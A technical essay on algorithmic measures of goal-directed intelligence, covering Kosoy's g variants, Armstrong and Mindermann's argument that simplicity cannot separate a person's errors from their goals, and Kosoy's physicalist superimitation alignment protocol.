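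This ambiguity affected a measurement in an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, who enlarged the target area in a grid world from one square to as many as four. Reaching the area became weaker evidence of pursuing the original goal, because more policies could do it. But the best policy still headed for the nearest target squares, so it looked strongly directed at the narrower goal of reaching only those squares. A prior based on description length can choose between the two goals, but which one is shorter depends on the language used to describe them.

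Orseau and colleagues themselves call their definition of agency relative, but some results are more sensitive to the prior than others. A change of one or two bits in the prior could reverse the result for a thermostat, but not for the triangle that went straight to its balloon.

Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could help to choose a frame, and for some choices it can. The triangle's path is far more probable if goals can change than if they can't, which is evidence for including goal switches. But a device that contains a planner makes exactly the same predictions as the agent it copies, so no observation can distinguish them. The choice between them depends only on the prior, including whether it penalises the planner's running time.

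## Measuring goal-directedness by what it costs to match a policy

Vanessa Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence, $g$, is the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the observed one, judged by some goal and some belief about the world, minus the complexity of that goal and belief. If the goal and belief take 100 bits to describe, and no policy under 1,000 bits does as well by them as the observed one, then $g$ is at least 900. The measure doesn't compare a system's description as an agent with its description as a device.

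### Why a short goal isn't enough

Every policy $\pi$ is optimal for some utility function $U$ and some prior $\zeta$ over environments, because one can always contrive a goal or a belief to fit it. The simplest definition of goal-directedness, which requires only that such a $U$ and $\zeta$ exist, would therefore count every policy as goal-directed.

The natural fix is to limit the complexity of the goal $U$ and the prior $\zeta$, but a fixed limit such as 50 bits would mean different things on different machines, because $K$ is defined only up to a constant. Kosoy therefore looks for cases where the policy is far more complex than the goal and prior that explain it, and where this gap can grow without bound.

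With $K$, such a gap seems impossible. "The optimal policy for $U$ and $\zeta$" is itself a description of the policy, so

$$K(\pi) \le K(U) + K(\zeta) + O(1)$$

The constant is the length of a planner, which also limited the odds in favour of an agent when a device could contain a planner.

### A complexity with five prices

Kosoy's first repair was to charge for computation, because a goal can be much cheaper to evaluate than to achieve. She treats a policy as an automaton with a finite number of internal states. At each step it reads an observation, chooses an action (possibly at random) and moves to its next state. A circuit $R$ of logic gates computes one such step, and a program $P$ prints the circuit. This gives five quantities:

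| Quantity | What it measures | How it enters the total |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Length of $P$ in bits | Directly, at a price of 1 |
| Computation time | Size of $R$ | As a logarithm |
| Computation space | Depth of $R$, or the logarithm of the number of states if that is larger | Directly |
| Precomputation time | Steps $P$ takes to run | As a logarithm |
| Precomputation space | Memory $P$ needs | Directly |

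The complexity $C$ is a weighted sum of the five terms, with weights chosen by the user. Precomputation corresponds to training a system, and computation to running it afterwards. If precomputation time has a weight of 1 and the other three resources have a weight of 0, $C$ is the Levin complexity of the circuit.

Weighting precomputation and per-move computation separately can distinguish policies that compute in advance from those that compute at every move. For example, two hypothetical policies each have a 200-bit program. One trains for $2^{60}$ steps and then uses $2^{30}$ gates per move, while the other uses $2^{60}$ gates per move. Printing a circuit takes at least as many steps as it has gates, so the second policy also needs about $2^{60}$ steps of precomputation. If both time weights are 1 and the space weight is 0, the totals are $200 + 60 + 30 = 290$ and $200 + 60 + 60 = 320$.

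Utility functions have a $C$ too, since an automaton can read the history and a circuit can turn its state into a reward. Environments with finitely many hidden states get one in the same way, and weighting each of them in proportion to $2^{-C}$ gives a baseline prior, $\zeta_0$. A policy $\pi$ then has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are some $U$ and $\zeta$ such that every policy $\pi'$ with at least as much expected utility as $\pi$ satisfies

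$$C(\pi') \ge D_{KL}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + C(U) + g$$

The middle term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief $\zeta$ departs from the baseline. If no finite automaton can match $\pi$, $g$ is infinite, and Kosoy calls the policy "perfectly goal-directed".

A large policy does not score higher just because it is large. Suppose a chess network has 100 million bits of weights, the goal of winning takes 500 bits to describe, and a 300-bit planner can play perfectly by searching for $2^{200}$ steps. Under $K$, an 800-bit program that combines the goal and the planner matches the network, so the gap for this goal is at most 300 bits.

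Counting time as part of complexity widens the gap. With both time weights at 1, the search adds 400 bits to the rival policy. If the circuit that evaluates the goal has $2^{20}$ gates and takes $2^{20}$ steps to print, it adds 40 bits to the goal, and the limit becomes $1{,}200 - 540 = 660$. With both weights at 5, the limit becomes $2{,}800 - 700 = 2{,}100$. A less complex search that plays as well as the network would lower all these limits. So the time weights largely determine how high a chess player can score, and the definition doesn't specify them.

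### The wrapper objection

A commenter on Kosoy's post doubted that the gap could ever be large, because a small "wrapper" program can turn any deterministic policy into a reward function. This function rewards the agent only if it has so far done exactly what the policy would do. Every such policy therefore optimizes some reward function that takes only slightly more code than the policy itself.

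Kosoy replied that the measure rules out such goals because it subtracts their complexity. The wrapped goal is about as complex as the policy, so the gap is about zero. A goal counts as a good explanation only if it is much simpler than the policy.

The commenter then pointed out that the wrapper also works in reverse. It can recover the policy from the reward by trying each action and picking the one that is rewarded. Any way of compressing the reward therefore compresses the policy too, so the commenter asked how the policy could ever be much more complex than the goal. Kosoy answered that this argument holds for the wrapped goal but not for other goals, and I think the chess example shows why she is right.

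The wrapped goal rewards only one action at each step, and checking each action once is enough to find it. "Win at chess" gives no reward until the game ends, so turning that goal into moves takes a search, and $C$ includes the computation used in that search.

### The version without a time limit

Kosoy later noticed that her reason for bringing in computation was mistaken. The bound $K(\pi) \le K(U) + K(\zeta) + O(1)$ requires a program that computes the best policy from the goal and the prior, because $K$ counts only programs. The Solomonoff prior is a mixture of computable hypotheses but isn't computable itself, so defining a policy as "the optimal policy for $U$ and the Solomonoff prior" doesn't provide such a program. The unbounded version of $g$ therefore keeps the same condition, with $K$ in place of $C$ and the Solomonoff prior as $\zeta_0$.

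A computable policy can need many bits to match an optimal one, because the best action depends on which short programs will eventually produce output. Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, contains this information in the most compressed form. Its first $k$ bits are enough to work out which programs of up to $k$ bits halt, and no program much shorter than $k$ bits can produce them. Kosoy notes in a comment on her research overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), that a policy could use some of these bits to approximate performance under the Solomonoff prior, but that they would lengthen its description.

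### What the divergence demands of a belief

If we write both priors as weights on hypotheses $\nu$, the divergence is

$$D_{KL}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) = \sum_\nu \zeta_0(\nu) \log_2 \frac{\zeta_0(\nu)}{\zeta(\nu)}$$

The same prior can be written as a mixture in many ways, and Kosoy takes the smallest value over all of them. The sum is infinite if $\zeta$ gives zero weight to a hypothesis that has positive weight in $\zeta_0$. So $\zeta$ has to give some probability to every such hypothesis, which is why Kosoy calls it non-dogmatic. Dividing every weight in $\zeta$ by 100 adds only $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, to the sum.

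But the average uses the weights of $\zeta_0$, so the penalty depends on how much probability $\zeta$ takes away from the baseline hypotheses and hardly at all on where $\zeta$ puts it. This leaves a loophole. For example, a "typist" policy types a fixed string of a million coin tosses whatever it observes. Let $\zeta$ assign 99 per cent probability to a red light coming on after the first wrong key, and the remaining one per cent to $\zeta_0$. The goal is to see no red light in the first million rounds.

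The typist's expected utility is at least 0.99. A policy can match that only if it almost always types the same string, and any policy that does so needs about a million bits. The penalty for the belief is at most 6.6 bits and the goal is short, so $g$ is close to a million for a policy that only repeats noise. Kosoy writes that nobody can cheat by encoding the policy in the prior, but the formula as written allows it.

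Swapping the two priors in the divergence wouldn't be enough. A belief that gives the red light a probability of only 51 per cent still rules out most rivals, and it would require about 51 per cent of the string's million bits, leaving a gap of nearly 490,000 bits.

The 2023 overview has a different formula, under the name "Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure". As *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines it,

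$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\left( \min_{\pi' :\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M \pi'}[U] \,\ge\, \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M \pi}[U]} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U,M) \right)$$

Here $M$ ranges over universal machines, $\zeta_M$ is the Solomonoff prior of the machine $M$, and $K(U,M)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies both the goal and the machine. Including the machine in this length closes the loophole, because a machine whose prior assigns 99 per cent probability to the typist's string has to contain that string. Describing the machine then takes about a million bits, and the gap disappears.

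### What follows from the new formula

Any policy matches itself, so the minimum in the formula is at most the policy's own complexity, $K(\pi)$, and so is $g$, up to a constant. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests reading $g$ as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. The bound also implies that every computable policy has a finite $g$, and that a perfectly goal-directed policy must be uncomputable.

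Changing the reference machine shifts $g$ by at most a constant. The formula ranges over the priors of all universal machines, so only its two complexity terms depend on the reference machine, and the invariance theorem bounds the change in each by a constant. The Legg–Hutter score has no such guarantee because its weights depend on the reference machine. Kosoy claimed the same invariance for the earlier formula, but the argument is less direct because the divergence in that formula is an average over a prior that changes with the machine.

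Kosoy lists AIXI as having infinite $g$, but this doesn't hold for every goal and machine. $g$ is infinite when no computable policy can match the agent's performance, and optimality alone doesn't guarantee that. For some goals and machines, the optimal policy is as simple as "always take action 1", which is computable, so its $g$ is at most a few bits.

Her list also includes computable policies with arbitrarily high $g$, close to the policy's full complexity. But a powerful optimizer can have a low $g$. A commenter considers a program that approximates AIXI for a goal $\hat U$ and improves as a parameter $n$ grows. Its complexity is $c + K(\hat U) + K(n)$, where $c$ is the length of the general algorithm. If $n = A(k,k)$, where $A$ is the Ackermann function, then $n$ soon exceeds any tower of exponents one could write down as $k$ grows, but describing it takes only about $\log_2 k$ bits.

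The commenter then bounds the gap for whichever goal $\bar U$ explains this program best:

- If $\bar U$ is at most $c$ bits simpler than $\hat U$, the program's own length limits the gap to $2c + \log_2 k$.
- If $\bar U$ is simpler than that, the same algorithm aimed directly at $\bar U$ should do at least as well, which limits the gap to $c + \log_2 k$.

With $c = 300$ and $k = 1{,}024$, $g$ is at most 610 bits, however much computation the program uses. The commenter doesn't call this a proof, because the second case assumes that the redirected program performs equally well. Kosoy accepted the point. She regards the unbounded version as a toy model and expects a realistic model to use a measure like $C$ or, better, a measure based on a prior that an agent can use with limited computation.

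How $g$ behaves for small machines is also an open question. A policy with $n$ internal states has a complexity of order $n \log n$, because its table lists a next state for each state and observation. With 1,000 states, two observations and two actions, that is about 22,000 bits. Kosoy asks whether $g$ can grow in proportion to $n$ for infinitely many $n$. One reader suggested that it can't, since a short program could try every machine up to a given size and imitate the best. Kosoy replied that the program couldn't tell which was best, because performance under the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. She also doesn't know how densely the possible values of $g$ are spaced.

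### The chance that a random policy does as well

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, has its own version of $g$. "Infra-Bayesian" means that a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and a policy is judged by the worst case in the set. The theory removes the boundary between agent and environment, so the agent is a program $G$ that the universe may or may not run. Each hypothesis covers both physical states and the outputs of computations, and a "bridge transform" determines from the hypothesis which computations the universe runs. The agent's loss depends on those computations.

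The definition is

$$g(G \mid \xi; \zeta, L) = -\log \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\left[ L_{\text{pol}}(\ulcorner G \urcorner, \pi, \zeta) \le L_{\text{pol}}(\ulcorner G \urcorner, G^*, \zeta) \right]$$

where $\ulcorner G \urcorner$ is the agent's source code, $G^*$ is the policy it carries out, and $L_{\text{pol}}$ is the expected loss of a policy. A random policy comes from the distribution $\xi$, for which Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent, $g$ is 10 bits. The formula subtracts nothing for the goal because the loss function $L$ is fixed in advance, though Kosoy says that a version that searches over loss functions would be easy to write.

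This measure is close to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "optimization power", which measures how small a share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the actual one. It depends on the agent's source code as well as its outward behaviour. The policy also includes how the agent uses any computer it can run programs on, which Kosoy compares to the agent's conscious thoughts. The measure is never infinite, because the definition doesn't apply to uncomputable agents.

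The original theory also allowed only losses that never increase when more computations run, so the measure had no suitable loss for an agent that considers some worlds worse than no world at all. Kosoy has since added notes to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reporting a seemingly satisfactory solution and a new name for the theory, "Formal Computational Realism".

The same overview gives a probability version for agents with an ordinary boundary:

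$$g'(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\left( \log \frac{1}{\Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]\right]} - K(U,M) \right)$$

A third version, $g''$, averages over goals and machines instead of taking the best pair. Up to a constant, $g'$ is never larger than $g$ or $g''$. The first bound holds because the simplest matching policy alone contributes $2^{-K}$ to the probability, and the second because the best pair is one term in the average. Kosoy lists as an open problem whether the three agree up to a constant.

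The set of complex strings from the discussion of the coding theorem suggests that $g$ and $g'$ don't agree. That set had a high total probability but no simple member, and a guessing game can produce a similar set. The agent types a million bits, and the environment then runs a random program. If the program finishes, the environment shows a red light when the output matches the typed string and a green light otherwise. The goal is to see green. The chance of red is $m(x)$ for the typed string $x$, so the best strings are those that no short program prints.

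The other environments in the prior must not change this ranking. Leike and Hutter's trick of swapping actions at random can hide the agent's first million actions from those environments, and the resulting machine is still universal and has a short description.

Suppose the typist's string has about the average risk of red. A large share of all strings do at least as well, but each of them has complexity of about a million bits or more, since a shorter program would make the string easier to guess. The gap in $g$ is therefore nearly a million bits. But a policy drawn from $\xi$ types one of these strings with probability around $2^{-29}$, and 29 bits is less than the length of the game's description. So this game makes the typist highly goal-directed according to $g$ but adds nothing to its score under $g'$.

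The example depends on three conditions. The utility must be settled once the light shows, even if the environment stops later. The policies must be deterministic, as they are in the 2023 formula, because otherwise "type a million coin tosses" would be a short policy with exactly the average risk. Finally, no program can be able to compute the expected utilities. If one could, it could list the winning policies, so the simplest of them couldn't be much more complex than the list and its total probability imply.

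The difference matters for Kosoy's conjecture that intelligence rarely arises by chance. Under this conjecture, if a program $\varpi$ uses coin tosses to produce a policy, the expected $g$ of that policy is at most about $K(\varpi)$. A program that outputs its coin tosses is very short, but the policy it typically produces has an enormous $g$ in the guessing game. The conjecture therefore fails for $g$ under the conditions above.

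Under $g'$, a policy drawn from $\varpi$ is very unlikely to score far above $K(\varpi)$. To score $t$ with a goal and machine that take $k$ bits to describe, a policy must rank in the top $2^{-(t+k)}$ of policies drawn from $\xi$, and a policy drawn from $\xi$ does so with probability at most $2^{-(t+k)}$. The weights $2^{-k}$ of all goals and machines sum to at most one, so the total chance of scoring $t$ with any of them is at most $2^{-t}$. Drawing the policy from $\varpi$ instead raises this chance by a factor of at most about $2^{K(\varpi)}$, which still leaves it tiny when $t$ is far above $K(\varpi)$.

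Kosoy slightly prefers $g$ because she can show that some policies have a $g$ close to their full complexity and doesn't know whether the same holds for $g'$. The typist example is a reason to prefer $g'$.

### Ability and effort

Because $g$ combines having a goal with being good at achieving it, an agent that tries hard but has little ability gets a low score, since a low-complexity policy can match its performance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by comparing a model's performance on a task with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than random choice. For example, if random choices build a tower of height 2 and the model's measured skills would allow a height of 10, a model that reaches 8 scores 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if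 it makes full use of the skill it has.

This requires a known task and separate tests of the relevant skills, whereas $g$ involves a search over goals and requires only the policy. But nobody can calculate the unbounded $g$ of a language model, even for a single fixed goal, because $K$ and expected utility under the Solomonoff prior are both uncomputable.

Some behavioural measures have difficulty with unreachable goals. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if a mouse can't get the cheese whatever it does, wandering at random may look the same as pursuing it. Under $g$, the mouse gets no credit for that goal, because the simplest possible policy does equally well and the formula still subtracts the goal's complexity. A mouse that would pursue the cheese if it could reach it also gets no credit, unless the prior includes worlds where it can.

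### Does an intelligent policy have only one goal?

MacDermott and colleagues distinguish how far a system can be seen as optimizing a goal from which goal it is optimizing. Kosoy hopes that a high enough $g$ would also nearly settle which goal it is. She originally conjectured that if a policy is highly intelligent according to two different pairs of goal and belief, then the optimal policy for one pair is also nearly optimal for the other. A commenter objected that this wouldn't identify the goal, since different goals can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that the aim is to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal, but said she thought her formal statement was false and that another version might work.

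The 2023 version fixes the prior $\zeta$ and searches only over goals:

$$g_0(\pi) = \sup_U \left( \min_{\pi' :\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U] \,\ge\, \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]} K(\pi') - K(U) \right)$$

The candidates for the policy's goal are the utility functions that come close to this maximum. Changing the machine that defines $K$ could change which goal scores highest. Kosoy expects this to happen for a rock, which has no natural goal, but hopes that the answer becomes stable as $g_0$ grows.

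She then conjectured that if the same policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, the functions must be "locally equivalent", meaning that around any given history, one is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Frank_R, a commenter, proposed two ways this might fail.

One suggestion was to square the utilities, which doesn't change which outcome is best. Kosoy answered that squaring changes choices under uncertainty. A guaranteed utility of 0.5 beats an even chance of 0 or 0.9, which is worth 0.45 on average. After squaring, the guaranteed option is worth 0.25 and the gamble 0.405, so the gamble becomes the better choice.

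Frank_R's other proposal was to change the utility in a state the optimal policy never reaches, such as a strange position on a go board. Kosoy agreed that this refutes the conjecture, because the policy remains optimal if the utility is set to zero after an action it never takes. She marked the conjecture as false in the text but noted that other versions might be true.

Another reader, in a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, found a counterexample on the path that the policy does take. Both utility functions rise with the number of opening rounds that follow a fixed pattern, but at different rates, so neither is a rescaling of the other. Under a suitable prior, "always take action 1" is optimal for both. That policy is simple enough that its $g_0$ is about zero, so the example doesn't rule out a conjecture limited to policies with infinite $g_0$. The reader suspected that those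 policies have the same problem but couldn't find an example.

No repaired version appears to have a proof. The later papers that Kosoy lists concern online learning and guarantees for decision-making under uncertainty. Her programme needs this work too, but it doesn't settle whether a high $g$ identifies a goal.

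## Inferring a person's goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring what someone wants from what they do. An AI system could use it to learn a person's goals and then pursue them more effectively than the person can. Most methods assume that people choose the best available action apart from random errors, but people also make systematic errors. An observer who doesn't know which errors someone makes has to infer the errors and the goals from the same behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that the observer can't separate the errors from the goals by preferring simple explanations.

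### A planner and a reward

Their argument assumes that behaviour has two components. A reward function $R$ gives each action in each state a value between −1 and 1. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills, biases and weaknesses. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. More data would not help the observer choose between compatible pairs, since they all predict the same behaviour.

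Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. Without an assumption about the planner, then, behaviour is no evidence about the reward. Take a smoker who buys a pack of cigarettes every morning and throws it away every evening, and suppose that this person really does want to quit. At least five pairs fit:

| Pair | Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
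|---|---|---|---|
| True | Plans well but gives in to cravings | Good health | Wants to quit and fails every morning |
| Indifferent | Ignores the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the smoker does, 0 for anything else | Wants to buy a pack every morning and throw it away every evening |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the smoker does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do anything else and always makes the worst choice |
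| Reversed | The true planner, aimed at the negative of its reward | Bad health | Wants to be ill and is bad at it |

Most people would pick the first pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair "reasonable", meaning it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs "degenerate".

### What the additive constant decides

The obvious remedy is to give each pair the weight $2^{-K(p,R)}$. But any compatible pair already contains a description of the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces it. A short program can then turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner $p_\pi$, which always outputs $\pi$, this means that

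$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

for every compatible pair $(p,R)$, and the same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. The constant $c$ is the length of the conversion program. It depends on the reference machine, and someone could build a machine that encodes the true pair as a single 0, much as Hibbard did with chess. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which these conversions add only a few bits.

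The inequality alone doesn't show that favouring simplicity leads to the wrong pair. If $c$ is 20 bits, the true pair could still be a million times more probable than each degenerate one. The argument must also assume that the true pair is much more complex than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and support it with evidence about human judgement.

One example is anchoring. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes the prices people would pay, but a reasonable pair needs further information to specify how much of each price is a mistake. People's judgements about this differ between cultures, and one person's can change with the order of the questions. Philosophers and economists have also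 looked for a simple rule that extracts goals from behaviour, without success. This is decent evidence that the extra information exists, but it doesn't show how much there is. If it came to 1,000 bits, the degenerate pairs would be favoured by a factor of about $2^{1000}$.

The argument for the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds a few bits at most, and reversing them again restores the original, so the two complexities are always close. If the reversal adds five bits, the reversed pair has 1/32 of the true pair's weight. If these were the only two candidates, an AI that maximised expected reward would still pursue the right goal, with the reward scaled to 31/33 of its original size. On a machine where the reversed pair is five bits shorter than the true pair, the AI would pursue the exact opposite goal, and no observation of the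 person could correct it.

### Why charging for time doesn't help

A degenerate pair might seem slow to compute, because the greedy planner has to evaluate the reward of every action to find the best one, and each evaluation runs the person's whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that penalize long running times. $Kt$ adds the logarithm of the running time, and a harsher measure adds the running time itself.

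Suppose the true planner takes 3,000 bits, the true reward takes 1,000, and computing an action takes $2^{40}$ steps. The true pair then has a $Kt$ of 4,040. An indifferent planner can include both programs and run the planner on the reward, which might add 20 bits of instructions and almost no time, for a total of 4,060. A greedy planner with 1,024 possible actions runs the policy 1,024 times, but this adds only 10 bits to the logarithm of the running time.

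Under the harsher measure, repeating the computation 1,024 times would greatly increase complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this repetition by letting the planner read the reward function's source code. If the code has the form "1 if the action is what this policy would do, 0 otherwise", the planner runs the policy once and returns the same action. They only sketch the proof, but the construction is simple.

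The same conversions apply to every program in a speed prior's sum, so they also limit how strongly these priors can favour the true pair over a degenerate one. Under $S_{Kt}$, the true pair can be at most about $2^c$ times as probable, where $c$ now includes the logarithm of any slowdown. Under $S_{\text{Fast}}$, which counts length twice, the limit can be as high as $2^{2c}$.

Counting running time can still help the true pair a little. Under $K$, the shortest description of someone's behaviour might be an extremely slow simulation of the physical world, and a degenerate pair can use it. Under $Kt$, the person's actual goals and methods may give the lowest-complexity way to compute the behaviour. In the example, the true pair would then be 20 bits simpler than the indifferent one. But that difference wouldn't determine what the smoker wants, because the same code can be divided between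 planner and reward in different ways. Moving the craving from the planner to the reward makes it something the smoker wants instead of a weakness, and barely changes the total length or running time.

Other restrictions fail for similar reasons. Limiting only the planner's complexity allows the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward's complexity allows the indifferent pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude both pairs, but a planner that is indifferent on some days and greedy on others could meet that requirement.

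### What a required gap rules out

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* takes the opposite view, that behaviour can reveal a goal. Kosoy's measure $g$ looks for a goal that is much simpler than any policy that does as well by it, and none of the problematic pairs supplies one:

- With a reward of zero, every policy does equally well. The simplest policy takes almost no bits, so there is no gap.
- The greedy pair's reward contains the whole policy, so the goal is about as complex as the behaviour it explains.
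- By the anti-greedy pair's reward, the person does as badly as possible, so any policy does at least as well.
- Someone who is reasonably good at pursuing their real goal does badly by its negative, and a trivial policy would usually do better.

The measure rejects these pairs because it assumes that the planner achieves a person's goals better than simple policies would. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference requires "normative assumptions" of this kind, which observation can't supply. Kosoy's proposal is therefore compatible with their theorem, even though she presents it as a reply.

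The assumption is least reliable where people fail systematically. A policy of never buying cigarettes is very simple and is better for the smoker's health than what the smoker does. Suppose that matching the rest of the smoker's life takes a 10,000-bit policy. If health is part of the goal, a rival policy can match the smoker overall by not smoking, even if it does worse at everything else, so perhaps 9,000 bits are enough. If the goal instead includes the daily ritual with the pack, its description might grow by 60 bits, but any policy that matches the smoker must now perform the ritual, which also takes about 60 bits. The gap is then larger with the ritual than with health, so anyone using $g$ to infer the smoker's goal would mistake the failure for a preference.

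Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives a partial answer. It notes that people who learn about an irrational habit tend to change it, and suggests that such habits come from limited resources or noise instead of from the person's goals. A complete policy includes what the smoker would do if offered an effective treatment. If the smoker would accept it and never buy another pack, the ritual explains the whole policy less well. Nobody has proved that such evidence is always enough or that, as hoped, a high $g$ nearly determines the goal.

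### Physicalist superimitation

Kosoy proposes using an inferred goal for "superimitation", in which an AI receives a person's policy and pursues the same goals much better. The inference presumably becomes exact only as $g$ goes to infinity, but a person with infinite $g$ would already be optimal, so the AI could not improve on them. For anyone else, errors in the inferred goal could cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater ability. Kosoy suggests giving the AI better computing hardware, so that it can run programs faster than the person can, or run programs that the person can't run at all. There is still no theorem showing that the gain from better hardware would exceed the loss from these errors.

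Physicalist superimitation is a full alignment protocol built on this idea and on infra-Bayesian physicalism. It specifies what the AI should optimise, not an algorithm for doing so:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, work out which programs are running.
2. Score those programs for agency.
3. Identify the user among the agents.
4. Infer the user's utility function.
5. Discard hypotheses that have no user, several users or, in an earlier version, suspicious agents in the AI's past.
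6. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility, using each remaining hypothesis's own version of the user's goals.

The hypotheses are weighted by a simplicity prior, which plays the role of Solomonoff's prior. A time-bounded prior would almost certainly exclude the real universe, because it would be too slow to simulate. The AI would therefore need hypotheses that only partially describe the world. Infra-Bayesian theory allows such hypotheses by using sets of probability distributions.

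**Finding the programs.** Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* introduced the bridge transform, which finds the programs the universe has run by identifying which mathematical answers the physical facts depend on. If a calculator shows the result of 7 × 9, a different answer would have changed the display, so the universe has run that computation. This step needs no complexity measure beyond the prior, but it takes a lot of computation. Ten yes-or-no computations have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and the transform works with sets of combinations, of which there are $2^{1024}$. A time limit on each program wouldn't reduce that number, so a practical version needs a compact way to represent the sets.

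The agency score is a version of $g$, based on $K$ or on a simplicity prior over policies. If the measure ignores computation time, a short program that uses an enormous amount of computation can get a low $g$, so the detector could miss a powerful AI. Counting computation would make this less likely. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also warns that if the agency threshold is wrong and another agent is in the room, the system could mix that agent's goals with the person's.

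The physicalist score can also use more than outward behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the calculations behind it differ. Kosoy's framework can treat the computations an agent consults internally as part of its policy, and she tentatively suspects that these would include some of human mental life.

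**Identifying the user.** The AI starts in a room with one person, who can see everything it displays and whom it can watch through a camera. Each affects what the other observes strongly, and more directly than any other agent does. The protocol identifies the user by this causal loop. It considers the user only as they were before the AI began to influence them, so the AI gains nothing by changing their goals. Several programs may count as equivalent descriptions of the user, and Kosoy expects to choose between them by description complexity. Also penalizing running time would rule out descriptions that are short but take extremely long to run.

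The protocol infers the user's utility function by looking for the goal that gives the user the highest $g$. $K$ counts only the length of a goal's description, while Kosoy's resource-based measure $C$ also counts the time needed to evaluate the goal. "As few people as possible get malaria" may be short to state, given a suitable vocabulary, but evaluating it exactly could require simulating a large part of the world. Counting evaluation time reduces that goal's advantage over a goal about what the user can directly see. It also makes the policy harder to match, so the net effect depends on the weights for length and time, which nobody has derived.

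**Discarding hypotheses.** In the earlier version, an agent is a "precursor" of the AI if it could have acted so that the AI never existed. The user and the designers are both precursors. If a hypothesis also includes a precursor that is not a human, an animal or a known AI, the protocol discards it as a probable hostile hypothesis, one whose predictions serve some other agent's aims. The classifier would use the agents' computing resources, a rough model of human brains and $g$. A time-bounded $g$ could help it better distinguish a person from a program that relies on vast computation, but Kosoy had no concrete plan for building the classifier.

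She later suggested that a conjecture might make the filter unnecessary. The conjecture is that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. An ordinary agent's prior is about its own observations, so two such agents can disagree about whether they are in a simulation. Physicalist agents have no privileged viewpoint, and anyone who simulates the AI closely enough to fool it must also simulate the user it is watching. If the conjecture holds and people are physicalist agents, the AI should end up only with beliefs the user would accept.

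The conjecture is informal, and the phrase "similar priors" leaves another additive constant unspecified. This constant matters little if the AI can learn from its mistakes, but if some mistakes are irreversible, the constant can determine whether the AI makes one. Replacing $K$ with $Kt$ makes the constant harder to control, because the invariance theorem is weaker for $Kt$.

### How confident Kosoy is

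*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the protocol informal and "fairly speculative", and says that the case for a general mathematical theory of agents is much stronger than the case for using it this way. Kosoy is fairly optimistic that the wider programme will lead to a solution, but less sure that it will arrive in time. She considers the protocol the only one with a plausible account of how to keep a learning system from adopting hostile hypotheses without limiting its abilities much. Kosoy's funding proposal in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* describes the protocol more modestly, as "one candidate approach".

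One gap has narrowed since 2023, because new definitions in April 2025 removed the physicalist theory's restriction on losses. An agent can now prefer that some computations, such as simulated torture, never run. The protocol is now called "computational superimitation". Kosoy has said she hopes to build superintelligence on it or a successor, but only after much more theory and tests on scaled-down models. She supports a moratorium that would bind her own group, but doesn't commit to waiting for academic consensus if there is none.

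### The search for a rich and efficient prior

None of these steps is practical with a Solomonoff prior, and a speed prior is still far too slow. Kosoy suspects that limits on running time fail because they are unrelated to how programs are built from parts.

She instead wants a "frugal universal prior" that favours simple hypotheses and is rich enough to describe the real world. Finding a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis should be feasible, and so should learning which hypothesis is right without losing much reward, at least if no mistake is irreversible.

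Existing methods meet some of these requirements. An agent can learn to act well in polynomial time if its environment has few states. But a world of 30 objects with ten possible states each has $10^{30}$ states. These methods also usually have no preference for simplicity. If some actions are irreversible, approximating the best policy is NP-hard even with few deterministic hypotheses, so probably no polynomial-time method exists.

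An environment with a short description can still take a long time to learn. If an environment gives a reward for entering a 20-bit password, describing it takes about 20 bits more than describing one with no password, but finding the password takes about half a million guesses on average. Kosoy suggests treating information like this password as noise that an agent can't be expected to learn.

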